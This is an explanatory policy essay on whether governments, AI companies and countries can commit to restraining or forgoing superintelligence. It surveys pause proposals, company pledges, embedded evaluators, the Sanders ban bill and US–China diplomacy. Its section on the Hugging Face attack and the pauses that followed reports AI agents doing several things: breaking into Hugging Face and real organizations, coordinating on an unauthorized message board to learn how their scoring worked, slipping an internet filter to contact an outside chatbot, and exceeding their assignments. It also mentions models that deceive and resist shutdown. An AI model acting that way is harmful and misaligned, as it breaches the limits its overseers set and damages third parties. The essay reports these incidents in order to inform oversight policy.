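Carlsmith's March 2026 essay makes a detailed case for restraint that can end. He thinks safe development depends on three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. AI systems may come to do most of the safety research, but they will still need time for it.

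Carlsmith particularly wants governments and companies to be able to stop if they get stronger evidence of danger, and he calls creating this ability "building the brakes". Someone who is unsure about the danger can support this without supporting a halt today. The work has to start early because secure chip controls could take years to develop. Carlsmith expects political support to grow as AI changes people's lives, and he cites the Allies' mobilization of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as evidence of what countries can do when they see a grave threat.

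A single developer can show restraint by "burning a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety, but only for as long as the head start lasts. It can also drop out, but the others will keep racing. Carlsmith therefore focuses on collective restraint. He thinks the race may be a trust dilemma. In his example, a country that rushes ahead alone has a 50% chance of causing extinction, while the risk is 10% if both countries go slowly.

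Carlsmith is most hopeful about regulation within a country. A company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system is safe, and a neutral regulator would decide whether to approve it. Competitors would never see the company's secrets. Inspections between the United States and China would be harder, because each side would expect the other's inspectors to pass on what they learned. Any leaked algorithms would help secret projects and so shorten the time that a pause could safely last. The countries could share everything, but the leader would then give up its lead. Carlsmith thinks AI evaluators or more neutral inspectors might help, but he does not claim to have solved the problem.

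### How safe is safe enough

Delay has downsides even if every country cooperates. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that humanity faces roughly a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk those dangers pose during that year. The required reduction is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now versus future generations. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this.

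Suppose the risk of losing control starts at 20% and falls by a quarter with each year of delay. The first year removes 5 percentage points and the eighth removes only about 0.7. Someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive would end the delay after seven years, with the risk at 2.7%. Someone who counted only the survival of civilization would wait 14 years, until the risk was about 0.4%. These two people could agree on every scientific question and still disagree by seven years about when to end the delay.

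Carlsmith therefore objects to requiring formal proof or overwhelming consensus before development resumes. He would compare the costs and benefits of waiting at each new level of capability, and might relax the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. This approach would adapt to events better than the *Statement on Superintelligence* does, but it would make the promise less credible. If a rival's progress can justify relaxing the standard, people could cite rumors of secret projects as a reason to restart.

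The harm from waiting can also change. If the AI that the promise still allows reduces disease and makes pandemics less likely, a long delay becomes easier to justify, but if it helps terrorists make biological weapons faster than defenses improve, delay becomes more dangerous.

### How long restraint could hold

Carlsmith doubts that restraint could last for decades, mainly because algorithms would keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, although automated research could speed it up. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems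 for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

Whether a few years would be enough depends on what people are waiting for. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the research on keeping more capable AI under control. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most ways of enhancing people's intelligence to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the method, use it and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work.

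Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be "a serious mistake". He also thinks humanity will not have that choice, because restraint will be too imperfect to last. He treats both a global pause and reliance on tool AI as temporary stages.

Even if he is right about enforcement, that doesn't mean the promise should contain an exit. A permanent promise that collapsed after ten years would still have delayed superintelligence by ten years. Its disadvantage is that governments might have done nothing to prepare for the collapse, because preparing would have looked like planning to cheat. This would be much less of a problem if they had allowed safety research and agreed on emergency procedures.

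### Planning for the deal to fail

The AI Futures Project also assumes that no agreement will last forever. In its scenario *AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would have arrived without government action. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Cheaper computing would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics during the delay.

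The project calls a complete halt Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives its view that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". The project would prefer Plan S if the deal were stable and if training more capable AI early on did little for safety. Otherwise, it would use the time to build AI at the level of top human experts, keep it in secure data centers and have it work on the safety of later systems. If the deal then failed after three years, people would at least have that research.

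One member of the team estimates a 35 to 40% chance that a deal will dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If that risk stayed constant, a deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years intact and a 5 to 8% chance of lasting thirty. These odds are a strong argument against relying on a permanent promise, but they are also a problem for Plan A, which needs about ten years. The same team member thinks better AI could produce technology that makes the deal more stable, in which case the risk would fall over time.

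Critics who want a longer halt think that Plan A takes the world too close to the danger. Regulators would have to judge one system after another correctly for years, and a single mistake could be fatal. The rule "Do not train new AI" is much easier to understand and check. One critic adds that a simple stopping point may make the deal stronger, since any further training would be an obvious breach. Some critics want to gain more than 25 years.

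People also disagree about how dangerous Plan A's accumulated chips would be after a collapse. According to Forethought, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, argues, however, that the speed of a new race may not be a major cause of the danger, and that the risk would probably depend partly on how much people have learned about making AI safe.

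One supporter of a halt proposes that governments destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. Countries would then need years to rebuild before they could race at full speed, which would make a permanent promise much more believable. But destroying the chips and factories would take computing power away from medicine and the rest of the economy, and it might make cheating more rewarding. Kokotajlo points out that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little advantage when permitted projects have far more, but might gain a great deal if the chip industry has been dismantled.

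### The power needed to enforce a permanent ban

A permanent ban would have to be enforced indefinitely, and as computing gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller machines and more people. Ball argued that preventing superintelligence everywhere would require a global organization with essentially unchecked power. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself. A ban meant to stop anyone from seizing lasting control over humanity could thus give its enforcers a different kind of lasting control.

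Siméon, another participant in the exchange with Ball, replied that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without centralizing power. Carlsmith makes a similar point about domestic regulators, noting that the agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build them and that several companies can still compete. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denies that its deal would create a global central planner. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, since one company or government might win the race.

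A permanent ban might need less concentrated power than a conditional one. Carlsmith's concern about centralization is greatest for agreements that try to approve further development, because countries may end up pooling their work in a single project. Under a permanent ban, no official chooses who builds superintelligence, and the inspectors do not control one themselves. The inspectors would still have wide powers to search and punish, which a government could use against its political opponents.

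Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work public and including sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date unless its members renew them. A permanent promise could still include a sunset clause if the clause applied only to the inspectors. Countries would promise never to build the system, and they would vote every ten years, for example, on who may search for it and how. But if a great power refused to renew the inspections, the ban would remain in force with nobody able to check compliance, much like the Biological Weapons Convention.

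## What AI companies have promised and whether they kept to it

No leading AI company has promised never to build a superintelligence capable of taking over. Some have promised to stop if a system looks uncontrollable, or to slow down while safety work catches up, but each decides for itself when its promise applies.

### The nearest things to a promise to abstain

OpenAI made one of the oldest of these pledges in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the pledge because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

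If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one fewer competitor, but someone would still build AGI, with OpenAI's help. The promise also doesn't require OpenAI to act while it believes that it is ahead or that its rivals are careless. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company no longer makes the promise, although the charter was still on its website in June. Altman wrote in April that AGI is like a "ring of power", and that the only solution is to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. Sharing it might ease the fear of domination, but it does not make AI easier to control, and more developers would have to keep any promise not to build superintelligence.

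Microsoft has come closest to forgoing such a system. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, pledged not to "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) reported that, a month earlier, he said developers should treat superintelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals as an "anti-goal". In an article for interest.co.nz, he proposed building superintelligence for particular domains instead, which is close to Aguirre's idea of tool AI.

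Microsoft had less to give up than the leading AI companies. When it announced its superintelligence team in November 2025, Suleyman expected the team to need a year or two to produce frontier models (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios thought this might make Microsoft's systems costlier or less efficient than its rivals'. The pledge covers only loss of control, not domination by the system's owner. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which has not made the same pledge.

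Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on November 22, 2026, opposing a "handover" of society to AI. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Wang argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof, so AI would soon automate it. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes passages in which he finds it hard to imagine people controlling either unconstrained recursive self-improvement or a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He also calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be safe.

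Wang wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on it. The next day, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all companies to use "the vast majority" of their computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improvement. An inspector with access to a company's records could check whether it followed such a rule, but the rule would still leave room for a great deal of dangerous research. A company with a million H100s that reserved 90% of them for customers would have 100,000 left, enough to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations in about four months.

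Anthropic says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would learn this in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei would accept such a pause, his objection to pausing is about rivals, and a credible promise from them to pause too would address it. If he would refuse because he values the benefits of AI and thinks Anthropic can build it safely, his rivals' promises would make little difference.

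### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, used to commit the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

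The new rule allows for what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but it gives a company no reason to pause when the race is close. If two evenly matched companies both followed it, neither would have to stop, however dangerous their systems looked.

This reversal is the best evidence in the companies' conduct that fear of rivals affects how careful they are. It is not conclusive, because a company that wanted to keep its revenue growing could give the same reason. But Anthropic has been consistent in giving it. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a report by the company described a useful pause as one in which leading laboratories in several countries stop at the same time and can check on each other, which would require both the United States and China to take part.

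### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

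Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI discovered only four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. A company can keep a promise to stop when it loses control only if it notices the loss. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

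OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI soon stopped again after an agent got past an internet filter during training on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then paused all other training that involved tools for its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not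 reliably stay within the limits of its assignments.

Other companies slowed parts of their work too. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Wang says Meta delayed its Muse model for months to prioritize safety.

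In all these cases, companies slowed down because of their own incidents, test results or safety concerns, and no rival had promised anything in return. This is evidence against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible. However, the training pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks. A company with a lead of several months can stop for two weeks and stay ahead, so a pause that short is weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year. These episodes also don't show that a mutual promise would fail, since nobody has tried one.

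### Amodei's three steps and his ladder of agreements

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a way to slow the whole industry. Pressure from staff grew on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation.

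Amodei saw little point in a slowdown when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to display the faults that worried people. He compares studying those faults in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn how these faults arise. He thinks another year or two of such research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

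In his first step, every leading company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

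For this last step, Amodei describes four levels of possible agreements, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* examines. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require little of the United States and China because both have already given up such weapons by treaty. The second-highest is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), through which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers the highest level, a full pause, unlikely. None of these agreements would permanently rule out superintelligence.

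The New Indian Express argues that nobody knows how to enforce a speed limit on AI development. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Similarly, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators might see what satellites cannot, but China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators whom the other trusted.

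Amodei also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible, partly by limiting chip exports, so that they have time to be careful. The New Indian Express objects that this does nothing to make China want to stop. It points to Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The objection is right about China's incentives, but a larger lead can still reduce the danger from a race. In the earlier example with a clear leader, a laggard that raced had a 38% chance of winning. If export controls doubled the leader's advantage, that chance would fall to about 8%. But the controls may also lead China to see the whole plan as containment and refuse to join.

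Amodei's main rivals answered within days. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis was supportive too. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and The New Indian Express adds that none of the three specified a rate of progress. Trump and Chinese commentators rejected the proposal.

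Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would reduce misuse by customers but would not slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

In his second essay, Amodei turned his plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the most advanced development more generally. He says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time. Mowshowitz supports required risk reports but worries that companies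 could easily game them. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its real decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman's pledge to admit evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another's promise. On September 29, more companies made a weaker version of that pledge when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, among other measures. The accord is voluntary, and a company could comply with it without slowing down.

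Outsiders used to test models mostly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model that only the company is using might also tamper with its successor. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to do embedded evaluations. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that they may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

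Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as an outside evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares. It also announces that a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator.

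Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* cites sources who said that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

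OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

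Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The New Indian Express replies that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas an AI company chooses its evaluators and can end their contracts. It also reports the investor David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

Evaluators could still help companies verify a mutual promise to slow down. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to tell each company whether the other was slowing down. Its contracts would have to allow this, and the companies have been moving toward tighter secrecy. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

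### Whether pacing protects the leaders

In June 2026, Amodei called for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The economist George Stigler made the general argument half a century earlier, writing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express applies this to AI, arguing that requiring a certificate for every model with a certain ability could keep companies in the same ranking as on the day the rule took effect.

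Other technology executives have used this argument successfully. In August, according to the same article, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump to oppose a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. The proposal went no further. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a month later.

Anthropic's June proposal would exempt small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption would protect startups but not large companies that are trying to catch up. The New Indian Express gives another reason to doubt the charge of regulatory capture. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a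 company that controlled its regulators would presumably have avoided.

The charge is stronger against some kinds of slowdown than others. Suppose one company's AI is at level 100 and a rival's is at level 80. If the law lets each advance by at most 10 levels a year, the rival can never catch up. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 120, the leader has to stop after two years at that pace, and the rival catches up two years later. A promise to forgo takeover-capable superintelligence is a ceiling, so it would take away more of the leader's advantage than a yearly limit would. Amodei's proposals to stop rivals from copying models are more open to suspicion, because followers often catch up by training on the answers of a leader's model.

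### Competition law and the stock market

Amodei admits that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The New Indian Express describes what he wants as an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors agree to limit their progress. Without one, even offering to coordinate can be risky, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, may act against a company for inviting a competitor to collude, even if the competitor declines. A chief executive who publicly promised to pause if every rival did the same would therefore need legal advice. Companies take less legal risk when they jointly ask the government to impose a limit on all of them.

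The economic case for a joint slowdown makes the legal problem worse. Continuations argues that customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so all AI companies would gain by slowing down together, since they could spend less on data centers while their revenue caught up. This gives them a motive to keep the agreement, but competition authorities are most suspicious of agreements that make competitors richer by limiting what they offer. Governments that granted a waiver would have to ensure that it covered dangerous capabilities without also letting companies delay cheaper or better products.

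Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised the amount a slowdown could cost its owners. *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*, from the satirical newsletter therandomarchivist, puts the company's value briefly at $2 trillion, about what newspapers had expected, and each co-founder's holding at roughly $20 billion. At that valuation, a 5% fall in the shares after an announced pause would cost investors $100 billion. Thousands of employees also became millionaires on paper. Staff have pushed harder than almost anyone for a slowdown, but many could now lose money if one happens.

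Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can still lawfully put safety ahead of profit. They could defend a pause more easily if the company had warned investors from the start that it might stop training a profitable model, though such a warning would not commit it to pausing. American shareholders often sue when a company has misled them about a risk, and they have a weaker case if its prospectus described that risk plainly.

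## What governments and the public have been willing to accept

A government can make every company within its borders stop development at the same time, which no company can make its rivals do, but this doesn't end a race between countries. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China, which produce nearly all of the most capable AI, has promised to give up superintelligence. The American president says he wants to encourage it, while a bill in Congress would ban it permanently.

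### Trump's position

On September 22, 2026, President Trump said of AI at the United Nations General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also announced that American documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a meaning in the field.

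His speech is weak evidence that he wants a system able to take over the world, because he may simply have meant AI. The new vocabulary could still cause trouble for negotiators, since a treaty against "superintelligence" would, in the administration's language, be a treaty against all AI.

Trump repeated his position in November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, China. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called it "almost completely good" and said that "we have to watch it."

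American policy has taken the same approach. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. In June, Trump signed another order that set up a process for developers to show models to the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. The White House accord that companies signed in September is also voluntary.

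It is hard to tell how much a Chinese promise would change this. The administration says it must stay ahead of China, and a believable promise would weaken that argument. But it also expects AI to make the country richer, and Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy. If Sanders is right, Trump would still want American companies to go as fast as they can even if China gave up superintelligence.

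### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his own plan on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

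The bill treats a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests: it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of disempowerment. The second test comes close to takeover capability. The first would also forbid a system that outperformed people at most mental work but had no means of seizing power.

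The ban extends to systems that someone could easily modify to reach either level, according to *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* on the Spanish technology site Teknófilo. It also covers certain "precursor" abilities, such as substantially speeding up AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure, resisting shutdown, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving people to escape their oversight.

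Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' press release does warn that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research that leads to smarter AI. If a court read the list literally, companies might have to remove abilities from products that people use every day. Much would depend on how regulators interpreted words such as "substantially".

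Supporters still have good reason to include the precursors. Evaluators can test whether a system resists shutdown or breaks into a computer, but they can't test a takeover that way. A ban that applied only to systems already capable of a takeover would probably come too late. But including the precursors would set the line well below the systems people fear most, and the lower the line, the more useful AI the country gives up.

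A separate part of the bill would pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. The initial threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. GPT-4, released in 2023, would probably exceed it.

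During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, except to remove precursor abilities or disable the system. They also could not release covered models that were unreleased when the pause began. After the pause, they would need federal approval before deploying a covered model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet.

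The pause has no set end date and would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so its length would depend on the president and the Senate. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could extend it by leaving a few posts empty. To judge how long American restraint would last, a foreign government would have to guess who would win the next election.

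Company decision-makers, and people outside authorized companies, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the AI industry for 10 years, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". This would partly address the problem of a company too rich to be deterred by a fine, because it would lose what it broke the law to get.

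### The bill's chances, and what it would do to the race

Both versions are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on even much milder rules. An earlier Senate bill to set up a testing program for advanced systems has made no progress since September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

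The November elections improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, since unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January. Many Democrats have not endorsed the ban, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill is unlikely to become law before 2029 unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

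If the bill did pass, it would largely end the race among American companies to build superintelligence, because none of them would have to fear that another would build it first unless it suspected that company of breaking the law. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, were among those who publicly supported the bill.

The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the ban would apply to American companies in the meantime, whatever China did. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival should pause alone only if it puts C, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, above 8.86. For a state with the clear lead described earlier, the figure drops to about 1.35. A ban is therefore easier to defend if the United States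 is well ahead. But both figures are for a pause, after which the leader may still win, and a permanent ban would also give up the prize.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials speak about AI safety far more often than Trump does. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should always remain under human control. A few weeks later, China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot confidently accelerate without working brakes.

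Ding's comparison resembles what AI companies now call pacing, because a driver wants brakes in order to go fast safely. None of these statements commits China to forgoing anything, and they also serve its other interests. In the 2023 initiative, China objects to countries that obstruct others' AI development, which is plainly aimed at American limits on chip exports. In 2025 it proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation with headquarters in Shanghai. A government could have made the same statements whether it expected to win the race, expected to lose it or truly feared the technology.

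Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in late September. Reuters reported that they agreed to a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government has agreed to limit its AI development.

The two leaders may have gone a little further in Shenzhen. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting mentions this. When Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that agreement in their official accounts.

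An unwritten understanding is about as weak as a commitment can be, because Xi or Trump could break it and deny having made it. It also leaves "involved" undefined, so an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds could count as involved while having little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

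The understanding would limit only how systems are used, so both countries could still build more powerful ones. It may be most useful as practice for negotiating a promise to forgo superintelligence. If the two governments cannot put a rule requiring human involvement in writing, they are unlikely to agree on one that requires inspectors.

### What other countries can offer

Most countries could not build a superintelligence soon, so their promises not to would change little. In September, 22 of them, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) also reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" in a farewell address. Aguirre welcomed these appeals but wanted laws. He asked every country to license AI developers, hold their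 executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement.

Guterres made a more specific request at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, shortly before the end of his term. He asked governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. There is no proposal yet for what the shared rules should forbid. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster in poorer countries.

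The summit also showed the limits of what such countries can do. Guterres warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said the horse had "already bolted from the stables" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the companies' power.

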